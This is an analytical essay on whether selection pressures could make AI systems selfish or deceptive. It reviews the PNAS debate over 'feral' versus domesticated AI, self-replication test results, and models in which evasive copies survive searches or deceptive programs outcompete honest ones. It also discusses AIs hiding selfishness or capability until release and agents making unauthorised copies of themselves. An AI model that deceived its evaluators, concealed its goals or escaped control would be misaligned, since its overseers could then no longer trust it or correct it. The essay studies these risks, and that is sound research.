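Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, as Hendrycks acknowledges. Passengers want safe flights, regulators set standards, and an airline that neglects safety may go out of business. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest sources of energy by deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics predicted that competition would erode its safety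 standards.

Boudry and Friederich concede two differences. A nuclear reactor can fail in a fairly small number of known ways, so regulators know what to look for, while a general AI system could cause harm in ways that nobody has listed. Engineers also understand reactors and aeroplanes much better than the inside of a large AI model. They reply to the first point that an AI with many uses will face many tests and rules, none of which favours selfishness. They reply to the second that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but it did not make the potatoes selfish.

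The potatoes support this answer only in part. They show that breeding without understanding need not produce an agent with its own agenda, but can produce something harmful that nobody chose. Airline safety improved in part because crashes are hard to hide. But users' choices will not remove a harm that they cannot see, or one that they enjoy, as many enjoyed the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues shows how deliberate selection for one feature can be blind to another. The experimenters charged agents for every token, and accuracy collapsed even though no rule mentioned it. The Price equation shows why. Let $z$ be the number of tokens an agent uses and $u$ its accuracy, and suppose that each extra token lowers fitness by a fixed amount $b$, so that $w = a - bz$. Then

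$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,u) = -b\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,u).$$

Accuracy falls whenever agents that use more tokens tend to be more accurate. In the experiment, token use and accuracy were strongly correlated (0.82). Selection in this market was also harsh. In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder.

Boudry and Friederich could fairly answer that a customer who wanted correct sums would notice the errors and stop paying. Pilgrim and colleagues agree that poor agents are less likely to succeed where people check the work, but add that in some fields people cannot check it or do not bother. They also suspect that many other traits are linked in less predictable ways than showing one's working and getting the sum right. So even customers who choose carefully can select blindly for traits that come with the features they chose.

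### AI systems that foresee the selection criteria

An advanced AI system might know that its responses will decide whether people keep it, unlike a fox pup, which does not know that its reaction to a hand will decide whether it breeds. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build systems with situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what they are, how their developers trained them and how they affect the world, because such systems will be more powerful. They call a system like this selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. A selfish system that knew people discard selfish systems could hide its selfishness until they had released it.

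Boudry and Friederich grant that such an agent would undermine its own domestication, but they object that appealing to one threatens to make Hendrycks's argument circular. He needs to show that selection makes AI selfish, and an AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection is already selfish. For selection to be the cause, AI would have to become slightly more selfish each generation, over many generations, without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

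The charge of circularity works against one version of the story, but it does not cover evasion without foresight. Charles Ofria's digital organisms had no motive for holding back during his test, yet they did. Weeds also escaped weeding by coming to resemble crops, with no plan to do so. In Ofria's experiment, the steps that Boudry and Friederich consider unlikely did take place, because he had not yet noticed the problem. Logic cannot settle whether developers would notice in time, because that depends on their tests.

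An AI could also hide a goal that has nothing to do with survival. If its developers were likely to train away its interest in some project, it would have reasons to conceal that interest and to keep running until the project was done. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would have the same reasons to preserve themselves. Boudry and Friederich set it aside, since it does not depend on natural selection. They therefore argue only that selection for selfishness would not cause AI to deceive people, and say little about how likely deception is.

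### AI systems that design their successors

If AI systems designed new AI systems, people might no longer control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection still would not be blind, because an intelligent AI would choose its successors with foresight, perhaps more than human breeders have. They ask why a superintelligent system would submit to anything as clumsy as natural selection. They also see a trend in which people increasingly plan the crops, laws and technologies that their ancestors let develop by trial and error, and they argue that a greater intelligence would plan even more.

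This is plausible as a prediction about natural selection, but it offers people little protection, because a system with foresight would use it to pursue its own goals. A system that had a harmful goal and chose its successors carefully could be more dangerous than one whose successors varied at random. Boudry and Friederich agree that such scenarios should be taken seriously, and deny only that they are Darwinian.

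Existing systems of this kind still leave the final choice to people. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system, a program picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard the system as a step towards evolution without human control, because the agents improve the abilities they use to improve themselves. Boudry disagrees because an agent's chance of having descendants depends mostly on its scores on two sets of programming problems that people wrote. He seems right that people still do the selecting, although they no longer design the variants. As in Ofria's case, the outcome depends on whether the tests measure what people care about.

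### Breeders and ecosystems

The dispute continued in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, where Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* in April 2026. By evolvable AI they mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, as The Living Library reprints it, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control weakens. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. All of them agree that the ecosystem scenario is the dangerous one, but they disagree about how near it is and how well breeding would protect people until then.

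Müller and colleagues mainly object that developers select AI for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them or escape. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait made the cows or maize harder to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that manipulation does not require great intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

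Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate comes only from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection, not from intelligence itself. The chess example is weaker than he suggests, because no move on a chessboard affects who copies the program, while an AI agent that writes software and uses the internet can take many actions that could. But he is right to separate the ability to escape from the inclination to do so. Breeding for intelligence raises the ability, and Müller and colleagues need a further argument to show that it also raises the inclination.

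They also object that no single breeder is in charge. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and hobbyists, platforms and criminals will each select for something different. Boudry answers that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of farmers with different preferences produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages, and having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction. This is a fair answer about the average system but less reassuring about the worst one, because a feral population can start in a single place.

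According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". They reason that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

An evasive version is a danger only if it multiplies faster than searches delete it. Suppose defenders search for unauthorised copies at regular intervals, and each search deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of copies of a more evasive version. Let every copy multiply into $R$ copies between searches. After each search, an ordinary copy has left $0.01R$ copies on average and an evasive one $0.1R$. The evasive version therefore becomes ten times as common relative to the ordinary one every round, as Müller and colleagues fear. But if $R$ is 5, an evasive copy leaves only half a copy per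 round on average, so both versions die out. If $R$ is 20, it leaves two, and the evasive version spreads. Control doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to stop the most evasive version that is likely to arise. Slowing down copying also helps, and halving $R$ has the same effect as halving the share of copies that survive each search.

Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be hard to eliminate, and finds it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or through malice. He expects a long arms race but no catastrophe, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Neither precedent is very close. Computer viruses seldom evolve without human programmers. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but feral AI might one day be able to get the computers and electricity it needs without people. Boudry's better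 argument is that defenders would also have domesticated AI working for them.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat*, which *PNAS* published in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called Müller and colleagues' assessment of how close it is "overstated". Müller and colleagues replied that even human-controlled breeding can fail. They argued that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, as breeders judge animals, and that such tests can miss rare disasters.

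Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses. Developers who test it 10,000 times have about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Boudry responds, in *What Does AI Want*, that breeders have always judged animals by their behaviour without understanding what went on inside. This is true, but a single dog can do only limited damage, and dogs do not come in millions of identical copies that share the same hidden fault.

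The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception already emerges from training and could give AI systems leverage over people. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate text by people who deceive. He argues that a moth whose wings mimic something else gains offspring by it, which spreads its genes, whereas a deployed language model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

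This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier essay, where he writes that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. If so, deception affects which models spread. Deception lowers a model's fitness when people detect it, and may raise the model's fitness when it goes undetected and makes the model more popular. Boudry may still be right that no current model deceives people in order to be copied, but the feedback he says is missing exists wherever companies keep or drop models according to how they behave.

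Boudry is closer to Müller and colleagues on policy than their exchange suggests. He objects to their use of the precautionary principle because delaying a technology can also do harm, and he blames excessive caution about nuclear power for many deaths from air pollution. But he accepts that special care may be right when harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, and he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

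### How well AI systems can copy themselves

AI becomes feral only if it can copy itself without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023, measures some of the skills this would take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows that the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute found no evidence that models had tried to replicate spontaneously. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also says the early signs of autonomy appeared only in controlled experiments.

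The 60% comes from simplified tasks, so it does not mean that a model could escape and survive in six cases out of ten. The AI Security Institute says that a model that fails some of the tests in RepliBench, which measures the component skills, probably cannot replicate on its own, but that passing them all would not prove that it can. The tests run in sealed environments and, where possible, use simulated versions of outside services. As scores rise, the tests provide weaker evidence that models cannot replicate on their own.

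The figures also end in 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit request, and a 2026 paper in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. The AI Security Institute's later work concerns other kinds of unsanctioned behaviour. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It has also published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's security tests.

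Müller and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is evolution yet. An agent that breaks out of a test may still be running on its developer's computers, where the developer can shut it down. An agent that copies its weights to another computer has reproduced once, but the line ends if the copy runs out of money or someone deletes it before it can copy itself. If all the copies are identical, selection has no differences to act on, however many copies there are.

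Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to *PNAS*, propose that regulators ask "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check whether the system can start new instances of itself, whether those instances keep inherited features, whether the features can change, whether some versions do better than others, and whether the system has access to resources such as cloud computers. The inherited features could be prompts, memories or tools as well as weights. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents, which evolved through their prompts alone, met all these conditions, but not independently, since the experimenters' software made every copy and supplied the computing power.

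Rana and Singh propose that developers record which version descends from which, and use versions they can revoke. They would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. These rules are more specific than a demand for complete control, and an auditor could check whether a company follows them. The rules would do less about someone who downloads a model's weights and doesn't intend to follow them.

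## Does competition change goals or only behaviour?

An AI lineage that escaped human control might still care about people at first. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that this would last. He imagined a future in which some agents use part of their resources for things they value for their own sake, such as art, play and friendship, while their competitors use all of theirs to grow. The competitors gradually take over. Bostrom feared this could lead to a world of endless work, populated by minds that enjoy nothing and may not even be conscious.

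Suppose that two lineages of AI compete for computing power, and that both plan far ahead. One cares about people and the other cares only about its own spread. The selfish lineage grows by 10% per generation. The caring lineage spends 5% of its growth on people, so it grows by 9.5%. The ratio of caring to selfish copies then changes by a factor of 1.095/1.10 each generation. The number of generations it takes to halve is

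$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1.10/1.095)} \approx 152.$$

If the two lineages start at equal size, the caring one makes up a third of the total after 152 generations and about 1% after 1,000.

The caring lineage can help people more even as its share shrinks. Over those 152 generations it grows almost a million-fold, and so does its spending on people. Bostrom's worry becomes pressing once spare computing power runs out, because one lineage can then grow only if the other shrinks.

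But caring about people doesn't slow a lineage's growth until it diverts resources to them. If it postpones this and puts everything into growth, it also grows by 10%, and its size relative to its competitor's never changes. Competition would then have changed the lineage's behaviour but not its goals.

### Why selection might favour patience

*Why might the future be good?* (2013), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, drew a hopeful conclusion from instrumental convergence, which gives agents with different long-term goals the same reasons to survive and gather resources. Agents that plan well enough should therefore compete equally well whatever they ultimately want. Christiano argued that evolution on Earth looks different because animals rarely plan backwards from distant outcomes and need drives that make them eat and mate in the present. People plan further ahead, but they cannot copy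 their values precisely into their children, so selection has had little effect on those values. AI systems might be able both to plan far ahead and to copy their values precisely.

On this view, selection still acts on goals in one way, by favouring patience. Goals about what happens to oneself in the near future lose ground to goals about the distant future. Christiano thought that people's long-term wishes were fairly altruistic, so he expected the future to be more altruistic than the present. That conclusion depends on whose long-term goals enter the competition. A patient AI that wants to fill the universe with copies of itself does as well as a patient altruist, and it keeps most of the resources if it starts with them.

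Christiano returned to the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from the mathematics of games, where it is sometimes possible to prove that a player is not at a disadvantage because they could adopt the other player's strategy. In Christiano's version, whatever an unaligned AI (one with goals that people don't share) could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that its owner can decide later how to use it. Under this assumption a group only keeps its share, so people who started with 1% of the resources would end up with about 1%. Christiano meant it as a premise for other arguments, and discussed several ways it could fail.

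### Goals that cannot wait

Suppose people and an unaligned AI each own 50 units of resources, and people want to use 40 of theirs in the near future. That leaves people with 10 units for the long run against the AI's 50, or a sixth of the total. If both sides then invest equally well, people's share stays at a sixth. Christiano therefore thinks impatience gives AI a one-time advantage. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, replied in the comments that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value.

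Keeping people alive also cannot wait, and the cost recurs in every generation. How much it matters depends on whether the cost grows with the lineage. In the opening example it did, because the caring lineage always spent 5% of its growth. Suppose instead that it supports a fixed number of people at a fixed cost, which starts at the same 5% of growth. If the lineage's size is $N_t$ and starts at 1, then

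$$N_{t+1} = 1.1N_t - 0.005, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N_t = 0.95 \times 1.1^t + 0.05.$$

The lineage ends up about 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and its share stops falling. So a lineage that keeps growing could look after the people who already exist with little competitive disadvantage. Selection acts much more strongly against generosity that grows with wealth.

### Scruples

An agent cannot postpone a scruple against lying, because lying now breaks it even if the agent plans to be honest later. Hendrycks's point about weak side-constraints therefore holds despite Christiano's argument. If dishonesty raised growth from 10% to 10.5% per generation, the ratio of honest to dishonest copies would halve about every 153 generations, even if both lineages had the same ultimate goal.

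*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls traits like these dispositions, and notes that they can be largely independent of an agent's assigned goal but still affect how the agent pursues it. Competition could therefore make a lineage more ruthless without reducing its concern for people.

The evidence on whether dishonesty helps AI agents succeed is mixed. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bid against one another and revised their strategies after reflecting on the results. They became more deceptive even where honest strategies could succeed, because deceptive strategies carried over to new tasks better than honest ones. But in the simulated societies of *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), selfish language-model agents did badly in every setting. When resources were scarce, some of them attacked each other pre-emptively because they expected no help from other selfish agents. Agents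 that helped everyone did best when judging one another's character took a lot of effort. The results may differ because members of a society have to go on living with those they have cheated, while a bidder only has to win the bid.

Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argues that competition produced human kindness and honesty because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. This requires the repeated dealings and reputations that reciprocity depends on, as well as agents of roughly equal power who can't easily calculate when cheating would benefit them. People can follow rules such as "do not steal" instead of making that calculation. An AI that could make it in every case might cooperate most of the time without having any scruples.

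Deference to people may be a handicap too. Dai argued that an AI that respects its users' short-term wishes will also respect their mistakes, which an unaligned competitor can exploit. Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes, such as acquiring resources and staying in control of them, and that an AI could serve these with as much foresight as any competitor. Dai objected that Christiano seemed to treat these wishes as narrow when arguing that AI would be safe, but as broad when arguing that it could compete.

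### Copying errors and endless postponement

A lineage that postpones spending on people must keep its concern for them in the meantime. Suppose that in each generation one caring copy in 220 loses this concern but is otherwise unchanged. Half of the lineage has then stopped caring after 152 generations, which is as fast as the loss from spending 5% of growth. Selection does not correct these errors, because copies with and without the concern behave alike while they wait, so the concern is subject to drift. Selection does correct the opposite error, because a selfish copy that starts to spend on people grows more slowly than its relatives.

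The lineage could check that its copies share its values, but checking also takes resources. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that agents who don't care what their successors value don't have to use those resources. He also suggests that agents may gain an advantage if they come to value power and resources for their own sake. A lineage that began by gathering computing power for people's benefit could end up wanting it for its own sake.

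Even a lineage whose goals never change may not find a good time to stop saving. At 10% growth, waiting another generation gives it 10% more to spend. If $r$ is the chance that it loses its resources or its concern for people in that time, waiting is worthwhile as long as

$$1.1(1-r) > 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r < \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9\%.$$

With a risk of one in 220, the lineage does better in every generation by waiting than by spending, so people receive nothing while this growth lasts. Growth must eventually slow because matter and energy are limited. At the same risk, the lineage would start spending once growth fell below about 0.5% per generation.

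By then the caring lineage would need to be able to defend the resources it had saved. Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent he calls a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume. A locust might burn the resources of an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. If a caring lineage copied this strategy, it would destroy the resources it meant to use for people. Two lineages that both have some use for the resources can agree not to waste them, but a caring lineage could not make that bargain with a locust.

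One reader of the talk thought it about 80% likely that whoever reaches resources first can defend them with little effort, which would limit the damage locusts could do. A counterargument in the same discussion is that the most efficient large structures in space may be unable to dodge an attack.

### What people would experience while they waited

While it saves, a caring lineage treats people much as a selfish one would. It pays them for work it needs, outbids them for land and electricity, and gives nothing to those who have nothing to sell. People could not tell the two lineages apart by their behaviour, and many generations of people might die before the lineages behaved differently. A lineage that cared about humanity in general might decide that it could create people later, but one that cared about the people now alive would have a reason to support them, at the modest cost calculated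 above.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models the terms that people could get from an AI that gives their welfare no weight. Suppose that people need 20% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If they have no way to hurt the AI, it will agree to give them that share only if it would lose more than 20% of its output without them. Once their contribution falls to 10%, the AI will accept no deal that maintains their old standard of living. A caring lineage that postponed all its spending would offer the same terms.

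The AI could promise to make up for this later, but people might be unable to enforce the promise. Mohseni shows that, for this reason, people who can still halt the transition to more independent AI may halt it even when both sides would gain from continuing. Testing the AI may not help them decide, because a capable AI that expects people to halt it has a reason to hide its capability whether or not it cares about them.

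*Interactive Alignment* tests a form of postponed altruism. Language-model agents ran 100 farms that grew barley or hops, traded to make beer, and divided the beer between people and expansion. Each agent followed written principles, which it revised every round and which new farms inherited. When every agent started with a principle of giving people at least half of the beer, people received 14% of it over 100 rounds. This rose to 22% if the agents also refused to trade with partners not committed to sharing, and to 27% if they demanded that their partners be equally selective. Over the last 20 rounds or so, the figure averaged about 6%. Selection was one cause, and another was the agents' revisions, which tended to crowd out the principle of sharing.

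The paper's mathematical model shows why refusing to trade with selfish agents is not enough to stop them from outgrowing sharers. Suppose sharers give away half of their beer and trade only with each other, and selfish agents make up a fraction $u$ of the population. A selfish agent can then invest $u$ units of beer on average, and a sharer can invest $(1-u)/2$. Selfish agents therefore grow faster once they make up more than a third of the population.

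*Interactive Alignment* therefore proposes agents that share only when their own kind forms a large majority. In a minority, they act like selfish agents, trading with everyone and giving people nothing. With suitable thresholds, this type persists in the model, and in the experiment it shared more and for longer than the others. It relies on agents' ability to read each other's principles. It also gives people nothing when its numbers fall too low, which is when people would most need help.

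### An authority that changes the pay-offs

Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that could keep evolution under control. It might be a world government or a friendly superintelligent machine. Such an authority could change which behaviour makes a lineage grow fastest. In the opening example, suppose it takes 10% of the growth of any lineage that devotes nothing to people. The selfish lineage now grows by 9% and the caring one by 9.5%, so the ratio of caring to selfish copies doubles about every 151 generations.

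A far-sighted selfish lineage would respond by spending 5% of its growth on people to avoid the 10% tax. Both lineages would then grow by 9.5%. Selection between their goals would stop, as it did when the caring lineage postponed its spending, but now people would receive help from both. The authority would need to know only what each lineage spent, not what it wanted. Mohseni finds that when AI systems all care about people to some degree, each benefits when another does the spending. A tax would also deal with this problem.

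The authority would have to catch enough of those who evaded the tax. In Mohseni's model, selfish AI variants, which leave people nothing, spread if their expected penalty is smaller than the share of resources that caring variants give up. Suppose that caring variants leave people 5%, and that monitors catch a fifth of the selfish variants and confiscate half of their resources. The expected penalty is then 10%, so the caring variants win. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch a smaller share of offenders as selfishness spreads. With these numbers, selfish variants die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above half.

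An authority with this much power could do great harm. It would have to indefinitely prevent some agents from coming into existence or growing. Carlsmith warns of totalitarian rule and stagnation, and of incumbents who shut out newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. The factions or AI systems that ran the authority could also continue to compete with each other. Mohseni adds that control over something AI needs, such as chips, gives leverage only to those who have that control. If a small group had it, everyone else would depend on that group's goodwill.

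Carlsmith still thinks the best futures require substantial constraint on competition, at least against agents that value only growth. Lineages with other goals might accept some constraint voluntarily, because each could then spend resources on what it valued without falling behind the others. They would have to reach an agreement before any one of them became strong enough to ignore the rest. Mohseni similarly advises people to obtain binding commitments from AI while they can still halt its development.

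## Selection by imperfect human judgement

An authority that rewards AI systems for helping people has to recognise which ones help. Rice farmers had a similar problem with barnyard grass, a weed that grows in rice paddies. For centuries they pulled up the weeds they could tell apart from the rice. The weeds they missed produced the seed for later years, and barnyard grass gradually came to look like rice.

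### Weeds that resemble crops

Most barnyard grass sprawls along the ground and has red stems. The form that specialises in rice paddies grows upright and has green stems, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*. It looks especially like rice as a seedling. GROW's *Revised Barnyardgrass Factsheet* (2025) says that farmers often mistook the seedlings for rice and transplanted them into the paddies, where the grass escaped later weeding.

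The Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed in the 1930s that weeds evolve to resemble crops, but biologists kept debating the idea because evidence was lacking. A Chinese team led by Longjiang Fan tested it with barnyard grass. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* recounts that the team grew more than 800 samples from across China in an experimental paddy in 2017 and recorded the plants' shape, then did the same with about 250 of them in 2018. For the genetic analysis, published in 2019, the team sequenced 328 samples from the Yangtze basin and sorted them into mimics, non-mimics and a mixed group, according to Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019).

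The mimics had less genetic diversity than the non-mimics, as happens when a population descends from few survivors. Selection had also left traces in parts of the genome that contain 87 genes thought to affect a plant's shape, including one that controls the angle of its shoots. The mimics split off from ordinary barnyard grass about 1,000 years ago, under the Song dynasty. The human population was growing fast then, and a quick-ripening rice from Southeast Asia allowed two harvests a year in the Yangtze basin, so farmers may have begun to weed more intensively.

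The farmers acted as breeders by deciding which plants reproduced, though they didn't intend to breed a better weed and barnyard grass has no intentions. They judged seedlings by posture and colour, so selection favoured weeds that resembled rice in both. Barnyard grass is still a serious pest. *Barnyard Grass Stress Triggers Changes in Root Traits and Phytohormone Levels* gives an estimate of about 35% for worldwide losses of rice yield to competition from the weed, counting all its forms.

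Rye began in much the same way but became a useful crop. *Vavilovian Mimicry* (McElroy, 2014) describes how it arose as a weed of wheat and barley in western Asia. It first came to look like those crops, then evolved larger grains that stayed on the stalk until harvest. When farmers took wheat to places with colder winters and poorer soil, rye overtook it, and people began to grow rye deliberately.

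The difference seems to lie in which traits the farmers' methods selected for. A rye plant that dropped its grain early did not get into the next year's seed, and grain that stays on the stalk is useful to people. In barnyard grass, the trait selected for was a green stem, which is no use to anyone. McElroy calls rye an extreme case, since very few weeds become crops.

### AI systems that design their successors

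Harris asks what would happen if AI systems designed new AI systems and people decided which of them to run. Later mutations can reverse most biological ones, but a capable AI might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore replaces the usual model of mutation with a branching tree of possible programs. Each generation goes as follows:

1. Every running program proposes successors. Program $m$ proposes program $n$ with probability $Q_{nm}$.
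2. People decide how much computing power to give to the successors of program $m$. This amount, $f_m$, is the program's fitness.
3. The successors run on that computing power and propose successors of their own.

If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of computing power that runs program $m$ in generation $t$, then

$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t).$$

People control $f$, since they can refuse to run a program's proposals, but not $Q$, since they cannot choose what it proposes. Harris declines to describe what a program proposes as its intention, because its output follows mechanically from its code and the computer that runs it.

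The tree has no loops. A program can have many possible successors but only one possible parent, and even an exact copy counts as a new point on the tree. The tree is also extremely large. The number of different programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, although almost all of them would crash or do nothing.

A program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. If both start with one unit of computing power, A's line has 3 units after one generation and stays there. B's line has 1 unit after one generation, 3.4 after four and 38 after ten, when it makes up 93% of the total.

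Harris calls the relevant quantity the lineage exponent. It is the average factor by which a program's line of descendants multiplies per generation in the very long run:

$$g = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z(s)^{1/s},$$

where $Z(s)$ is the size of the line after $s$ generations, starting from one unit. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5. A successor can never have a higher exponent than its parent, because everything that descends from the successor also descends from the parent. Harris shows that when these long-run averages exist, any line whose exponent is lower than that of the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

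### Why fitness can fall, and what would make it converge

In this model, average fitness can fall even if people always give more computing power to better programs. Suppose each program proposes only one successor, which is half as fit as its parent. People can cut the successor's computing power, but they have nothing better to run, so fitness falls towards zero. Fisher's result that average fitness cannot fall assumes perfect copying, but here every successor may be a new design.

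Harris grants that it seems odd for an AI to design successors worse than itself, but says a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards something better. An AI might also do this if people reward programs for a skill, such as writing software, that has little to do with designing good successors.

Lasting decline cannot happen if fitness has an upper limit and at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of every program's successors are locked copies. Harris calls the second condition η-locking. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. Under these two assumptions, average fitness converges on the best value that any program in the tree can reach.

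For example, suppose the best reachable fitness is 2 and a tenth of all successors are locked copies. The leading group consists of the locked copies with a fitness above some level slightly below the best, such as 1.9. Its members only copy themselves, so none of their descendants leave the group, and at least one line in it multiplies by more than 1.9 per generation.

Everything outside the leading group multiplies by at most 1.9. This is true by definition for programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less. An unlocked program may be fitter, but its fitness is at most 2 and a tenth of its successors join the leading group, so the part of its line that stays outside multiplies by at most $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The leading group's share of the population therefore approaches 100%. The same argument works for any other level below 2, so average fitness must converge on 2.

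Locking is a strong requirement, and Harris shows that the result is much weaker without it. If we assume only that at least a tenth of each program's successors are as fit as their parent or fitter, the population's long-run growth factor is guaranteed to be at least a tenth of the best value, or 0.2 in this example. Average fitness may rise and fall forever.

Whether fitness has an upper limit also matters. Without one, a new program can be so successful that its successors far outnumber everything that came before, including the older locked copies. If most of those successors are failures, most of the population will be too, and this can happen repeatedly. People could impose a limit by capping how much computing power any program's successors receive.

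Developers could approximate locking by storing the weights of every model and continuing to run some of them unchanged. But locked copies keep a program's faults as well as its strengths. Harris also proves that, under these two assumptions, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so nearly all the computing power goes to programs that no longer design anything new. "Best reachable" is also a modest standard, because it covers only designs that some chain of successors from the original program would propose.

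### What happens to human benefit

Fitness in this model is whatever people reward, which may differ from what benefits them. Two programs with the same fitness can differ in benefit, and people may be unable to tell which is better even by reading the code. Harris lets $\mu(f)$ stand for the average benefit of programs with fitness $f$. Suppose that fitness converges on its best reachable value $f^*$. If $\mu$ is bounded (there is a limit to how good or bad the average can be) and continuous (it never jumps when fitness changes slightly), then expected benefit converges on $\mu(f^*)$.

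This is only good news if the fittest programs are good for people. Suppose that programs gain fitness up to a value of 1 by becoming more useful, and beyond that mainly by pleasing their evaluators at other people's expense, so that

$$\mu(f) = 2f - f^2.$$

Benefit then peaks at 1 when fitness is 1. If the highest reachable fitness is 2, selection takes the population past that peak and benefit settles at zero. All of Harris's conditions hold, and the evaluators would see only improvement after fitness passed 1.

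The theorem also assumes that the relation between fitness and benefit stays the same over time. If early programs received computing power for good work and later ones received the same amount through tricks, $\mu$ would change and the theorem would no longer apply.

Rare catastrophes can break the guarantee even when typical programs are good. Suppose each ordinary program provides 1 unit of benefit, but one program in a million does 10 million units of harm. The average benefit is then about $1 - 10 = -9$. If the harm a program can do is limited and harmful programs have low fitness, their share will eventually become small enough for the average to recover. Without such a limit, it may never recover. Harris gives the extreme case in which one program with zero fitness is infinitely harmful, so even a tiny chance of its appearing outweighs everything else.

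The theorem concerns only the long run, so a limit on harm may not be very reassuring. If a program designed in the tenth generation caused an irreversible disaster, it would not help that such programs would have become extremely rare by the thousandth.

### Capability and deception

Harris then splits fitness into two parts:

$$f = f_{\text{capability}} + f_{\text{deception}}.$$

Harris divides the computing power that a program receives into the part it gets by being useful and the part it gets by misleading its evaluators. "Deception" here need not be intentional, so a weed that looks like rice would count. Harris assumes that programs inherit usefulness and deceptiveness independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor.

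With locking and a limit on fitness, total fitness converges on its highest reachable value. Any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, so total fitness is highest when both are at their highest reachable levels. When people select for $f$, the programs' capability and deception therefore both converge on those levels.

To see how fast this could happen, suppose that all programs are equally capable, that honest ones have a fitness of 1.5, and that deceptive ones have a fitness of 2.0 because they also earn 0.5 by misleading evaluators. Successors inherit both traits exactly. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs then grows by a factor of $2.0/1.5 = 4/3$ each generation. If one program in 1,000 is deceptive at the start, the two kinds are equally common when

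$$\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t = 999, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{\ln 999}{\ln (4/3)} \approx 24.$$

Deceptive programs make up 3% of the population after 12 generations, about 50% after 24 and 99% after 40. Average fitness rises by a third over this period, from 1.5 to 2.0, while capability does not change. Evaluators who relied on their own ratings would conclude that the programs had become much better.

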